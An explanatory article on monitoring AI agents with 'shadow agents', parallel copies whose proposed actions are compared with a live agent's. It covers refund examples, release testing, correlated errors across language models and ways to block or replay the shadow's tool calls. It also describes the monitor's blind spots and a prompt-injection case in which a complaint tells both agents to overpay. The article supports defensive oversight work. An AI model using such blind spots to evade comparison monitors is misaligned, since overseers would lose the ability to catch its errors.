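# Shadow agents: monitoring an AI system by running a parallel copy and comparing what the two do

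## What a shadow agent is and how it works

A shadow agent is an AI system that runs alongside a working system, called the primary agent, and receives the same inputs but cannot act. Its operator records what it would have done and compares that with what the primary agent does. If the two differ by more than a set amount, a person or an automatic control receives an alert. Operators hope to catch errors, tampering or unwanted changes this way without having to describe every possible error in advance.

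Judging by the trade press and security firms, "shadow agent" in 2026 more often means an AI agent that employees run without their organisation's approval than a parallel copy used for monitoring. Kaganovich, of Google Cloud's security office, traces the more common usage back through "shadow AI" to "shadow IT", meaning software that a company's IT department never approved. SiliconANGLE's *Google Cloud report warns of AI-driven cyberattacks and global extortion surge* (2025) reported that Google's security forecast for 2026 warned of a "shadow agent challenge". Microsoft's *80 of fortune 500 use active ai agents* (2026) reported that 29% of employees had turned to unsanctioned agents for work. A security glossary, NHIMG's *Shadow Agent*, treats operational authority as the key trait of such an agent, meaning that it holds credentials and can call tools. A shadow agent in the monitoring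 sense has no such authority and is used to monitor a different system.

"Shadow agent" has no standard definition in the monitoring sense. Engineers also write of "shadow traffic", "shadow mode", "shadow deployment" and "shadow testing", sometimes for comparing a new system with an old one and sometimes for comparing it with human staff. Prefactor's *Shadow Testing (Agent)*, a vendor's glossary entry, is labelled "canonical definition", but it is evidence of little more than one vendor's use of the term. In all these usages, the system being tested receives live input, and its output is recorded but has no effect on the world.

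### One refund, two agents

For example, a shop might use an AI agent to handle refunds. A customer writes that a kettle arrived broken and asks for the money back. The agent reads the message, looks up the order, sees that the kettle cost £40, checks the shop's refund rules and pays £40 to the customer's card.

In *Detecting Shadow AI*, Canale and Soulis (2026) give a practical test for whether such software is an agent, which they needed to build a detector for unapproved agents on Windows computers. The software must reach a language model, run a loop that turns the model's output into actions, and have tools that act on its environment. *Visibility into AI Agents* (Chan, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) instead treats agency as a matter of degree. A system has more of it the more directly it acts in the world, the longer the horizons it acts over, and the less humans intervene. The refund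 agent easily passes the practical test but has a fairly low degree of agency because its tasks are short. It acts under both definitions, so a mistake in its output moves money.

An AI agent acts through tool calls, which are structured requests to use a function, giving its name and arguments, for instance `issue_refund(order=4471, amount=40)`. The language model only writes this text, and ordinary software reads it and issues the refund. Shadow running depends on this separation, because it lets an operator run a second agent and collect its requests without carrying them out.

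An agent's trajectory on a task is the full sequence of its outputs, its tool calls and the results of those calls. In the kettle example, the trajectory contains the order lookup, the order record, the refund request, the payment confirmation and the reply to the customer.

Now suppose the shop has just moved its agent to a new model. It keeps the old version, which staff trusted for a year, running as a shadow on the same messages. Another customer demands £400 for the distress caused by a £40 kettle. The new version proposes to pay £400 and the old version proposes £40. The measured difference between the two proposals is called a divergence. The old version is the reference, meaning whatever the operator compares the primary with. A reference can also be the same model run again, a different model, or the same model shown altered inputs.

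### The monitoring loop

In its simplest form the whole arrangement fits in a few lines:

```
for each step of the task:
    x = everything the primary has been shown so far
    a = primary.propose(x)
    b = shadow.propose(copy of x)

    result = execute(a)        # only a takes effect
    d = difference(a, b)
    record(x, a, b, d)

    if d > threshold:
        alert(reviewer)
```

The function `difference` turns two proposals into a number. A crude rule for the refund agent would score 1 if the two systems call different tools, and otherwise divide the difference between the two amounts by the larger amount. Proposals of £400 and £40 would then score 0.9, while proposals of £40 and £38 (say the old version deducted a delivery charge) would score 0.05. With a threshold of 0.2, the reviewer would be notified only about the first pair.

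The threshold can't be zero. Language models usually pick their words partly at random, so an unchanged agent may handle the same message differently on two runs. This difference is the agent's self-variation. According to *Validation-driven Deployment of LLM Inference Platforms for Agentic Workloads* (2026), which deals with releasing the platforms that serve such models, engineers have to separate regressions, meaning changes for the worse, from normal variation between runs. A threshold below the level of self-variation would send the reviewer many false alerts.

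The loop also compares the two agents at every step, because agents that match at the first step may diverge later. *AgentDiff* (2026) tested how agents respond to rewrites of their task, some of which changed the meaning and others only the presentation. Across 1,800 trajectories of Qwen2.5-14B, a small open model from 2024, the two kinds of rewrite looked about the same at the first step. From the second step onward, the meaning-changing rewrites pulled the agent's intermediate reasoning further from the original, and the disturbance ran about 0.17 steps deeper. The effect is small and the model is well behind current ones, but this is a clear case of runs that open with the same action and then diverge. If two refund agents both begin by looking up the order, that is little evidence that they will agree about the refund.

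The loop in the pseudocode executes the primary's proposal before comparing it with the shadow's, so the £400 has left the shop's account by the time the reviewer learns of it. The shop could hold the payment by moving `execute(a)` to the end of the loop and skipping it after an alert. This would add little delay for other customers, because the loop already waits for both proposals before paying anyone. A shop could avoid that wait by running the shadow separately after the payment, but it could then no longer use the comparison to stop a payment.

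### How a shadow differs from a monitor that reads transcripts

Most monitoring of agents examines what the agent did, rather than comparing it with what a parallel copy did. Chan and colleagues describe real-time monitoring, which analyses an agent's activity as it happens, and activity logs, which record it for later. Increasingly, the examiner is another language model acting as a judge.

*Safeguarding LLM Agents against Long-Horizon Threats via Shadow Memory* (2026) uses "shadow" to mean a short, security-focused summary of the agent's trajectory, not a second agent doing the task. One component writes this "shadow memory" and updates it at every turn. A judge model then reads the summary together with the action the agent is about to take, and returns a decision on the risk and a rationale.

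Suppose the shop asks such a judge whether the £400 refund is too much. The judge may have the refund rules, but it also has the customer's story and perhaps the primary's own reasoning in favour of paying. The shadow instead handles the same customer from the same starting point and proposes its own refund, without assessing the £400. The shop then has two decisions rather than one decision and an assessment of it.

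This gives the shadow two advantages. It must be able to process refunds, but it does not need a description of a bad one. It also does not need to see the primary's proposal or reasoning, so a persuasive but mistaken justification cannot reach it directly. A judge is more exposed to such justifications. The shadow-memory design never shows its summary to the agent, but the agent's behaviour can still influence the summary indirectly, according to the work describing the design. The shadow's protection is also limited, because the customer's message reaches both systems and, from the second step onward, the shadow's inputs may include the results of the primary's earlier actions.

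The disadvantages are at least as important. If one agent proposes paying £40 and the other £400, at least one proposal is wrong, but the comparison doesn't show which. A judge can explain its objection, and it can object to an action even when many agents would have done the same. The comparison raises no alert if the shadow would also have paid £400.

The two methods combine easily. Arize's *What Is Shadow Testing (LLMs / Agents)?*, a vendor's explanation of the term, describes using a judge model to grade the outputs of both versions. This judge has an easier task than one that reads a single transcript, because it can compare two outputs.

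### From parallel running to release testing

Running two systems in parallel to compare them is a much older practice than AI. A business that replaced its accounts system would often run the old and new systems side by side for an agreed period, put every invoice through both and compare the books. If the new system failed, the old one still had the correct figures. The business switched the old system off once the results had matched throughout that period. This is called parallel running, and its main drawback was that staff had to do everything twice.

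When two accounting systems run in parallel, their results should match to the penny, so any mismatch means that one of them is faulty or someone entered the data incorrectly. Two copies of an agent can act differently even when neither is at fault, which causes much of the difficulty of shadow running.

Online software removed the double typing, since a program can easily copy a live request to two systems. ezrules' *Shadow Deployment*, the documentation of a tool for running decision rules, describes the typical form. A candidate version of a rule runs on every incoming event alongside the live version. The software stores the candidate's results separately and does not return them to the caller. The documentation distinguishes this from backtesting, which runs the candidate on stored past events.

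For AI models, the shadow run has become one stage of a longer release process. *Behavioral Consistency in Machine Learning* (2026) describes a typical sequence. Engineers first test a candidate offline on a fixed set of prompts, then send it copies of live requests and record its outputs without returning them to users. The candidate then serves a small fraction of real traffic, a stage called a canary, before full promotion. The shadow stage exists because a fixed set of prompts doesn't reproduce the mix of lengths and loads in live traffic. *Governed Capability Evolution* (2026) offers some experimental support from upgrades to embodied agents, which control a physical body such as a robot. Isolated sandbox tests caught 60% of the regressions detected before activation, and shadow running caught the other 40%.

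A canary release exposes some customers to the new version's mistakes. *Building Customer Support AI Agents at 100M-User Scale* (2026) describes releasing new agent versions to between 1% and 5% of traffic while engineers watch the error rate and other measures. If the shop released the refund agent's new version this way, some customers would receive its refunds, including any wrong ones. A shadow run avoids this risk because customers never receive the shadow's refunds or reply to it, but the shop therefore learns nothing about how they would have reacted.

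How much caution an agent warrants depends on what it can do. *Evidence-Governed Adoption of Self-Generated Updates in Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) suggests that splitting traffic may be enough for an agent that only summarises documents, while an agent that can modify records or trigger outside workflows may need a shadow mode or human approval of each action. A refund agent modifies records and pays out money, so by this reasoning it should start in shadow mode.

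People, rather than a machine, can hold the authority to act. *Collaborative Human-Agent Protocol (CHAP)* (2026), a proposed standard for work shared between people and agents, defines three successive modes. In shadow mode, the protocol records an agent's output without delivering it. In trial mode, it delivers output subject to review of every result. In production mode, it delivers output under the organisation's policy. The evidence for moving an agent to the next mode includes how often it agrees with human decisions. *Risk-based test framework for LLM features in regulated software* (2026) also recommends that, in high-risk uses, a language model first run beside the existing workflow without anyone acting on its output.

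### Watching a live system

All of these works use the new system as the shadow. The same setup serves a second purpose if the operator swaps the roles. The new refund agent goes live as the primary, and the trusted old version becomes the shadow and can no longer pay anyone. "Primary" and "shadow" therefore indicate only which system can act, not which one the operator trusts. The operator trusts the primary in the first arrangement and the shadow in the second.

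In release testing, the shadow is the candidate version, and the team examines its divergences from the current version to decide whether it is ready. The team can take a week to review them because the candidate's proposed actions are never carried out. Many of the divergences may be improvements, since the new version was presumably meant to improve on the old one. The test ends when the team promotes or rejects the candidate.

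In live monitoring, a divergence is a reason to check the primary, which deals with real customers and real money. An alert that arrives a week late can only help the shop get the £400 back. Live monitoring also has no set end, so the trusted version becomes outdated. After a year, the shop may sell products and face complaints that its old agent handles badly, and the divergences will then reflect the shadow's weaknesses more than the primary's.

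A system can also move between the roles. *From AIOps Pipelines to Agentic Service Operations* (2026), a survey of agents that run and repair computer services, treats promotion as a reversible decision. An agent starts in a read-only shadow mode, investigating live alerts while humans keep the authority to make changes. If, after promotion, it starts taking more actions that the evidence doesn't support, or if the data it relies on changes in coverage, the survey recommends returning it to shadow mode until it qualifies for promotion again. For the refund agent, the old version or the staff would take over the payments while the new version went back to proposing them.

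Whichever way round the roles are, someone has to decide what a mismatch means. *Testing Agentic Service Systems* (2026) discusses this problem for a simulated laboratory that tests agents for scheduling factory work. It proposes that a later study connect an agent to live factory data in read-only mode, and it distinguishes three explanations for a mismatch. The agent may have failed under a constraint that the laboratory represented correctly. The laboratory may have omitted or misrepresented a real constraint, such as a change of shift. Or the evidence may be too ambiguous to tell. The paper warns that if researchers blame the agent for every mismatch, the laboratory becomes a biased evaluator of its own assumptions. A shop that assumes its old refund agent is always correct has the same problem, because if the refund rules did allow £400, the alert was caused by an error in the old agent.

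## Choosing the reference, and the errors both systems share

The shop in the refund example used its trusted old agent as the shadow. It could instead have run a second copy of the new agent, a model from another company, or a short program that applies the refund rules. Giving the same model an altered message also provides a reference, but this is mainly useful for finding out what caused an action. Each choice exposes different faults, but none reveals a fault that affects both systems in the same way.

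### Four possible references

An identical copy runs the same model with the same instructions and tools as the primary. If it proposes £40 where the primary proposes £400, the cause may be ordinary self-variation or something that happened to only one of the copies, such as an intruder editing its instructions or a server running with the wrong settings. Computer makers have long used identical copies to catch such local faults. *N-Variant Systems* (Cox, Evans and colleagues, 2006) describes Tandem's Integrity S2, a computer in which three synchronised processors executed the same instructions and a voter took the majority result. This protected customers against a failing processor, but not against an attack on a software flaw, because all three processors ran the same software.

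Copies of a language model have the same limitation. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) examined rough numerical estimates by 15 small models. When one model answered the same question repeatedly, its answers varied almost independently around its average answer, with correlations between −0.010 and 0.032. A second run can therefore reveal this variation, but not an error in the average, which every run shares. If the new refund agent has come to treat distress as grounds for compensation, its copy will usually propose £400 as well.

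An earlier approved version is better suited to finding out what an update changed. Agreement suggests that the update did not change this decision. If staff checked many of the old version's decisions, some of their confidence carries over to the new one. But the new version may have inherited faults that nobody noticed. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) gives an extreme example, in which two Meta models, one apparently an extension of the other, chose the same wrong option on 97% of the multiple-choice questions that both got wrong.

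A different model, ideally from a different company, is less likely to share the primary's faults, so agreement with it is better evidence that the primary is right. A divergence is harder to interpret, because either model may be wrong or both proposals may be acceptable. For example, one model might refund the customer's card while the other offers a replacement kettle, and the shop's rules may allow both. The comparison still won't reveal a fault if both models learned the same misconception or the shop gave both the same badly written rules.

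A rule-based controller is ordinary software, perhaps fifty lines that look up the order, check its date and reject any payment larger than what the customer paid. It can serve as the reference, although it isn't strictly a shadow agent because it isn't an AI system. When it rejects the £400 payment, the reviewer can see which rule the payment broke. It gives the same answer every time, and a persuasive customer can't influence it because it doesn't read the customer's message.

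For the same reason, the controller can't tell whether the kettle arrived broken. If the primary passes it this information, a customer who deceives the primary also deceives the controller, and the two will agree on a £40 refund for a kettle that works. The shop can reduce this problem by letting the controller read the order database directly, but no database will record the condition of every kettle.

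| Reference | What a difference may show | What agreement shows | Faults that stay invisible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identical copy | Chance variation, tampering with one copy, or a fault in one server | The agent reproduces its own decision | Errors in the model or its instructions, and inputs that mislead it |
| Earlier approved version | A regression or an improvement since approval | The update probably left this decision unchanged | Inherited faults, and new circumstances that neither version handles |
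| Different model | An error in either model, or two acceptable answers | Two models reached the same answer, though perhaps through the same mistake | Misconceptions common to both, and inputs or instructions that mislead both |
| Rule-based controller | A breach of a written rule, or a case that the rules handle badly | The action satisfies the rules | Anything outside the rules, errors in the rules, and false facts passed to the controller |

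### Variants that no single attack can fool

Researchers in computer security faced a harder version of this problem, because an attacker looks for inputs that defeat every copy at once. Cox and colleagues built copies that behave alike on normal requests but are designed to differ so that any attack of a particular class must fail on at least one of them. A component called the polygrapher sends each request to all the copies, and a monitor compares what they do.

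In one of their designs, the two variants use different memory addresses, the numbers by which a program finds its data. Valid addresses begin with the bit 0 in the first variant and with 1 in the second. Many attacks make a program write to a specific address that the attacker chooses. That address is invalid in one of the variants, so when that variant tries to use it, the operating system detects the error and the monitor stops both variants. This works even if the attacker knows the whole design.

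A second design tags each variant's instructions differently, so code that an attacker injects can't carry the right tag for both. The researchers tried this on an Apache web server whose encryption software had a known flaw, and the tags disrupted the attack. When they attacked a small server they had written with a deliberate flaw, one variant crashed before the compromised output could reach the client.

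The argument depends on two conditions. Normal equivalence means the variants stay in matching states as long as nobody attacks them. Detection means any input that compromises one variant must push another into a state that triggers the monitor's alarm. Where both conditions hold, the system comes close to guaranteeing detection, but only for the class of attack that the variation targets. For example, the address design doesn't stop attacks that use relative positions in memory, and the tags don't stop an attacker who reuses code already in the program.

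Neither condition carries over easily to AI agents. Self-variation breaks normal equivalence, and detection is a bigger problem. A customer might hide an instruction to pay £400 in the text of a complaint, which is a form of prompt injection, and both agents would read it. Agents have no equivalent of the first bit of an address to guarantee that an attack that works on one will fail on the other. Using a different model may make a double failure less likely, but it doesn't provide a guarantee.

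Gao, Reiter and Song (2005), in *Behavioral Distance for Intrusion Detection*, studied an arrangement closer to a shadow running a different model. They ran unmodified web servers on Linux and Windows and sent both the same requests. Their monitor compared system calls, which are a program's requests to the operating system, such as to open or write a file. Linux and Windows have different system calls, so the monitor couldn't simply check for a match.

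It learned the correspondence from 800 harmless requests instead. Calls that often occur together form a "phrase", and two phrases have a low distance if they tend to appear when the servers are doing the same job. For a new request, the monitor lines up the two sequences of phrases and adds up the distances:

```
Dist(s1, s2) = minimum over alignments of
               the sum of dist(phrase i of s1, phrase i of s2)
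```

Suppose one server opens, reads, writes and closes a file, while the other does the same but idles between reading and writing. The monitor can insert a blank into the shorter sequence so the remaining steps line up. It tries different alignments, keeps the one with the smallest total difference, and raises an alarm if that difference exceeds a threshold.

The researchers tested this against a disguised attack that opened a file and wrote to it while imitating normal behaviour. They first assumed the attacker was trying to evade an ordinary detector on one server and didn't know about the comparison. A threshold low enough to catch the best such attack gave false alarms on at most about 0.5% of harmless requests. Catching an attacker with a full copy of the distance table raised the false alarm rate to as much as 2.2%. Both results depend on the assumption that a single request can compromise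 only one of the two servers. That was plausible for injected machine code on Linux and Windows, but it is much less plausible for a misleading sentence sent to two language models.

A later version by the same researchers, *Behavioral Distance Measurement using Hidden Markov Models* (2006), used a statistical model of the call sequences and detected intrusions substantially more accurately. Their *Beyond Output Voting* explains that comparing the servers' replies isn't enough, because a hijacked server can return the correct page while it carries out the attack. A refund agent could likewise send the customer a normal reply and pay the money to someone else's card, so the shop has to compare tool calls as well as replies.

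### Separately written programs that fail together

Using a different model helps only to the extent that it makes different mistakes. Software engineers tested a similar assumption in the 1980s about N-version programming, in which separate programmers write several versions of a program from the same specification. A computer runs them all on the same input and takes the majority result. If each version failed once in a thousand cases, and the failures were independent, any given two would fail together once in a million.

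Some safety systems used two versions of a program and checked whether they agreed. *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) mentions the slat and flap system of the Airbus A310, which disconnected after a delay if its two programs differed too much. Swedish State Railways ran two signalling programs near Gothenburg and turned the signals red if they disagreed. These systems responded safely when the programs disagreed, but had no protection if both gave the same wrong output.

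To test whether failures were independent, Knight and Leveson had 27 students at two American universities each write a version of the same program, which had to decide from radar data whether to launch an interceptor against a missile. The students were told not to discuss the work with each other, and each program had to pass 200 random tests. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 programs on a million random cases and checked the results against another program in which they had considerable confidence.

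Of the 27 programs, 23 succeeded on more than 99.9% of the cases, and six of those never failed. If the failures were independent, the programs' individual failure rates would imply about 127 cases on which two or more failed together. There were 1,255, roughly ten times as many, and on two of them eight programs failed at once. The difference was about 100 standard deviations, far too large to be chance.

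About half of the faults affected two or more programs. Some of these were mistakes that competent people could easily make separately. For example, the programs had to check whether three points lay on a straight line, which is true if the angle between them is either 0 or 180 degrees, and more than one programmer forgot about 180 degrees. Using programs from two universities made no obvious difference, and the shared faults in the preliminary analysis all involved programs from both.

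The 1,255 cases overstate what a comparison would have missed. The researchers counted a failure if any of a program's 241 results was wrong, so two programs could fail on the same case with different wrong results. A monitor that compared all 241 would have detected the difference. The experiment also used small programs (327 to 1,004 lines) for a single application. Some proponents of N-version programming criticised the experiment, and Knight and Leveson, in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, accused them of inaccurate statements about it. The experiment's original report concluded only that engineers can't assume independence when they calculate reliability, not that N-version programming never helps. Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, went further and argued that experiments can't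 justify the assumption for software that must almost never fail.

*N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (2026) repeated the test with programs written by AI agents. The 48 programs produced 429 coincident failures, compared with about 115 expected if the programs had failed independently, and the pattern persisted across different agents and programming languages. Majority voting still reduced the average number of failures considerably.

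### How often language models share mistakes

Kim and colleagues measured how often language models make the same mistakes. They used the answers of 71 models to 14,042 multiple-choice questions from Stanford's Helm leaderboard, and the answers of 349 models to 12,032 questions from a leaderboard run by Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models. When both models in a pair got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time on average on Helm, compared with 33% if they had chosen randomly among the wrong options. On Hugging Face, the figures were 42% and 13%.

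Models shared more errors when they came from the same company or had the same underlying architecture. More accurate models also had more errors in common, even when their makers and architectures differed, so choosing a model from another company didn't remove the problem. One model from Google and one from the company Writer gave the same wrong answer on 99.87% of the questions that both missed. The researchers knew of no publicly stated connection between the two, so a buyer might well have assumed they were independent.

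Part of this agreement may come from the questions rather than the models, since some wrong options are more tempting than others. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) corrects for this by using other models' answers to estimate how tempting each wrong option is. The correction is useful for finding out why models fail together, but it doesn't help an operator catch a mistake that both agents make, because the comparison shows no difference whatever the cause.

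Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, approached the question with a measure called CAPA, for Chance Adjusted Probabilistic Agreement. It is needed because accurate systems agree often simply by being right. Two refund agents that are each right 96% of the time, and whose errors are independent, will both be right on about 92% of decisions. An agreement rate of 92% therefore tells the shop nothing about shared mistakes. CAPA removes this effect:

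```
CAPA = (observed agreement − expected agreement)
       / (1 − expected agreement)
```

The expected agreement is what two independent models with the same accuracies would reach. A score of 0 means the pair agrees no more than independent models would, and a higher score means their mistakes are more alike. The measure also uses the probabilities the models assign to each option, so it can distinguish a near tie from a confident choice.

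Goel and colleagues sorted 130 models into five bands by accuracy and compared models from different developers within each band. More capable models made more similar mistakes. They also found that language models acting as judges gave higher marks to models that resembled them, even after allowing for accuracy. Replacing the shadow with a judge model therefore doesn't avoid the problem, because the judge may approve an error it would have made itself. The evidence comes from multiple-choice questions, and the researchers did not establish why errors become more alike.

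Most of these models are now old, but more recent ones also fail together. *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (Chen, 2026) tested 67 models from 21 providers, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8. All 67 failed the same 17 of 330 mathematics problems (5.2%). A statistical model based on the correlations between pairs predicted that all of them would fail only about 2%, so adding a third or fourth shadow may help less than the pairwise figures suggest. Changing provider had a small effect in Chen's tests of 15 leading and cheaper models. The correlation between errors was 0.53 within a provider's family and 0.46 across families on one set of questions, and 0.40 and 0.38 on a harder set.

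*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) gives an even higher figure for identical mistakes. When models answered a question wrongly, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, below the best single model's 90.5%, but at least one of the 15 was right on 98.4%. This is more hopeful for monitoring than for voting, because a vote discards a correct minority answer, while a monitor can pass the disagreement to a person who may recognise the correct answer.

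Results for individual pairs of models vary a great deal. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared forecasts on 568 questions and found a correlation of 0.74 between the errors of Claude and Gemini, whereas human forecasters' errors typically correlate at 0.1 to 0.3. *Response drift across frontier large language models* (2026) found a correlation of only 0.12 between Claude and Gemini on 62 tasks, although the lower-scoring models in that study averaged 0.90 with one another. The studies used different tasks and measures of error, so their results don't necessarily conflict, but a shop can't assume that a published figure for a pair of models applies to refunds.

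The shop can estimate how often its own two agents share errors by running both on past cases that staff have checked, and counting how many of the primary's errors the shadow repeats. It will need a lot of cases. If the primary errs on 4% of decisions, 500 cases will contain only about 20 errors. If the shadow repeats 10 of them, the true share of repeated errors could plausibly be anywhere from 27% to 73%.

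### Errors that raise no alert

Suppose we measure both agents and find that each errs on 4% of decisions, and that the shadow repeats half of the primary's errors identically. Over 10,000 decisions, the primary makes 400 errors. The shadow proposes the same wrong action on 200 of them, so 2% of all decisions are wrong and raise no alert.

For simplicity, assume that the shadow is right on the primary's other 200 errors, which gives a reviewer a chance to catch them. The shadow also makes 200 errors where the primary is right, and these raise alerts too. If there are no other disagreements, the reviewer receives 400 alerts, half of them about real errors by the primary.

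The two agents agree on the remaining 9,600 decisions, and 200 of these are wrong. When they agree, the chance of an error is therefore about 2.1%, down from 4%. If their errors were independent, both agents would be wrong on only 0.04 × 0.04 = 0.16% of decisions, or 16 in 10,000, and some of those errors would differ and raise an alert. A designer who assumed independence would underestimate the number of errors that raise no alert by a factor of more than twelve.

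More generally, the rate of silent errors is the primary's error rate multiplied by the share of its errors that the shadow repeats. The 60% that Kim and colleagues found on Helm is a different measure, because it covers only questions that both models got wrong. At 60%, the shadow would repeat half of the primary's errors only if it were also wrong on about 83% of the questions the primary got wrong. The example assumes that the shadow repeats half, which will be too pessimistic for some pairs.

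The share also depends on what the shop compares. If it only records whether each agent pays or refuses, each decision can be wrong in only one way, so two mistaken agents always match. If it compares amounts and recipients, their mistakes can differ in more ways.

### Diversity and its price

Choosing a shadow that differs more from the primary can reduce shared errors. Suppose the shop switches to a shadow from another company that also errs on 4% of decisions but repeats only a quarter of the primary's errors. In 10,000 decisions, silent errors fall from 200 to 100, and the errors the reviewer could catch rise from 200 to 300.

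The new shadow also handles some cases differently without being wrong, for instance by offering a replacement kettle instead of a refund. If this happens on another 500 decisions, the reviewer receives 1,100 alerts: 300 about the primary's errors, 300 about the shadow's errors and 500 about harmless differences. The shop has exposed 100 more of the primary's errors, but the reviewer has 700 more alerts to check, and the share of alerts that concern the primary's errors has fallen from 50% to 27%. If the reviewer responds by skimming, the shop could easily catch fewer errors than before. It also has to pay for a second model.

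Gao and colleagues saw the same effect with web servers. Harmless requests produced small distances when Linux and Windows ran the same server program, and generally larger ones when they ran different programs. The effect on false alarms was less consistent. Against the fully informed attacker, the highest false-alarm rate was about 2.2% with different programs, but one pair of identical programs reached 1.9%.

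An organization could also get different errors by choosing a much weaker shadow, since Kim and colleagues found less overlap among less accurate models. This is usually a bad choice, because many of the additional differences would come from the shadow's own mistakes. A useful shadow is about as accurate as the primary but wrong on different cases. Chen similarly found that among combinations of similar quality, the one with less correlated errors did better.

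A second reference can also catch errors that the first misses. Cox and colleagues suggested running two of their constructed variants alongside a different web server, so that the variants would reliably catch one class of attack and the different server might catch others. The refund shop could similarly check every amount with a rule-based controller and use a different model to judge whether the complaint justifies a refund. The controller would stop the £400 payment even if both models had accepted the customer's argument.

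Neither addition would fix a badly written refund policy. *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* traced its shared faults to a few weaknesses in the specification, whereas Knight and Leveson did not think ambiguity explained theirs. If the shop's policy says that customers may receive "appropriate compensation" for distress, two quite different models could both read this as permission to pay £400. Rewriting that sentence would remove the error from both agents without adding any alerts.

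## Giving the shadow the same inputs without letting it act

Software that only writes text is easy to shadow, because the operator just has to store the shadow's answer. An agent is harder to shadow because it takes actions and then reads their results. When the refund agent pays a customer, the payment service returns a confirmation, the order's status changes to "refunded", and the agent takes both into account in its next step. The shadow's proposed refund never happens, so the shadow has no confirmation to read. The shop has to either give it a substitute response or stop it at that point.

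### Credentials and duplicate actions

If both refund agents could act, the customer would receive the money twice, and the shop would send two emails and open two support tickets. According to Arize, a shadow that executes real tool calls is a second production system with the same authority as the first and no oversight.

Giving the shadow its own credentials, which let it read orders but not make payments, is safer than instructing it not to pay anyone, because a model may not follow that instruction and a customer's message may contain an instruction to pay. Software between the shadow and its tools can then intercept each proposed payment, record it and return a reply to the shadow.

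The shadow needs read-only credentials as well as interception software, because the software can fail. Katta's *Run Your Agent in Shadow Mode Before You Trust It With Production* presents a small library that wraps an agent's real tools and blocks them while shadow mode is on. In one example, an environment variable turns shadow mode on. If someone forgot to set it on a new server, the agent would use its real tools, but with read-only credentials any payments it attempted would fail.

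Reading can have side effects too. Opening a message may mark it as read, and following a one-time link uses it up. An instruction hidden in a complaint could also lead the shadow to request a web page and include a customer's address in the request, which would reveal the address to whoever runs the site. The shop therefore has to restrict which systems the shadow can contact, as well as what it can change.

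### Live reads and fixed replies

The simplest working arrangement lets the shadow read live systems but blocks its writes. Arize considers this usually the right compromise, because lookups stay realistic and the record of blocked writes is useful. For example, a shop can add up the refunds that were blocked last week to see whether its new refund agent would have paid out twice as much as the old one.

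Live reads can make the comparison misleading when the two agents read at different times. If the shadow looks up the order a minute after the primary has refunded it, the record already shows a £40 refund, so a sensible shadow proposes nothing. The comparison then shows a £40 difference, although both agents acted correctly on what they saw. The shop can avoid this by fetching each record once and giving both agents the same copy, but this works only for records that both agents request.

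The shadow still needs a reply when a write is blocked, and a fixed reply is often wrong. Katta's library returns an empty value by default. The shadow may treat this as a failed payment and propose the refund again, so the log shows two proposed refunds where the agent would normally make one. A developer can choose a reply such as "ok" with a made-up payment number, but this hides real failures. If the customer's card has expired, the primary receives an error and offers store credit, while the shadow receives "ok" and closes the case. Katta acknowledges that an agent may behave differently in shadow mode if its decisions depend on what its tools return.

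A fixed reply does little harm if the payment is almost the last step. The harm is much greater in a long task with many writes, because each blocked write leaves the live records further from what the shadow has supposedly done. The interception software could remember the blocked writes and apply them to later lookups, so that the order shows the refund the shadow proposed. But the software would then have to imitate part of the order system, and the shop's engineers would have to update it whenever the real system changed.

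### Replaying the primary's results

An operator can instead record every result that the primary's tools return, and give the shadow the same result when it makes the same call. No tool runs twice, the shadow needs no credentials for the shop's systems, and both agents see the order as it stood at the same moment. This stops working when the shadow makes a call that the primary didn't, such as requesting the warehouse's photograph of the parcel, because there is no recorded result to return.

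Replay software also needs a rule for deciding whether a new call matches a recorded one. *Repair or Resample?* (2026), which uses replay to investigate failures in groups of agents, describes a strict rule: the software compares each new call's content and position in the run with the record, and ends the replay at the first mismatch. For a shadow, this rule would reliably find the first divergence but wouldn't show what the shadow would have done next.

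*Chronicle* (Chawla and Koul, 2026) describes a looser rule, used in a tool that turns recorded agent failures into tests. The first call to a tool receives that tool's first recorded result, the second call receives the second, and the replay fails if the number of calls differs. The rule doesn't detect calls made in a different order. Suppose the primary checked whether an order had been refunded and then issued the refund, while the shadow proposes the refund first and checks afterwards. The shadow would see its refund appear to succeed and then read "not refunded", so it might reasonably pay again.

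Recordings also go out of date. Chawla and Koul note that a replayed result is faithful only if it depends solely on the recorded input, which isn't true of a tool that reads a clock or a database. This hardly matters if the shadow runs a few seconds after the primary, but a team that tests a new refund agent on last month's recordings is testing it against last month's orders and stock.

A recording also can't show how a changed tool would respond. Chawla and Koul tested this on six small incidents, including one in which an agent had confused the order number with the refund amount. When they replayed every result, the test failed even after they had added a check to the tool to block the bad action, because the replay never ran the tool. When they ran the tool itself and replayed only the events leading up to it, the test failed on the old code and passed on the corrected code in all six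 cases. They wrote the incidents and the tests together and used a simulated model, so the results show that the method can work but not how often it would work in practice. They recommend pointing any destructive tool that runs live at a sandbox, an isolated environment where it can't do damage.

Some replay systems avoid mismatches by removing the agent's choices. *AgentReplay* (2026), a tool for comparing the speed of systems that serve models, follows the recorded sequence of calls without having the agent choose its actions again. This works for measuring speed, but it wouldn't work for a shadow, because the operator wants to compare the shadow's choices.

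### Simulated results

When no recorded result exists, another language model can make one up. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, used this method at OpenAI to test unreleased models. With coding agents, engineers often can't reconstruct every outside system as it was during the original session, and an unreleased model acting on live systems could cause the harm the test was meant to predict.

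The researchers took about 120,000 sessions in which OpenAI's employees had used its coding agent, Codex. A new model repeated the last part of each session, and a second model simulated the tools it called. The simulator could consult the original session, so it could answer a repeated call with the original result, including any service failure. It could also run some commands on a copy of the code from the time of the session, look up similar calls in other sessions, and read from network services without changing them.

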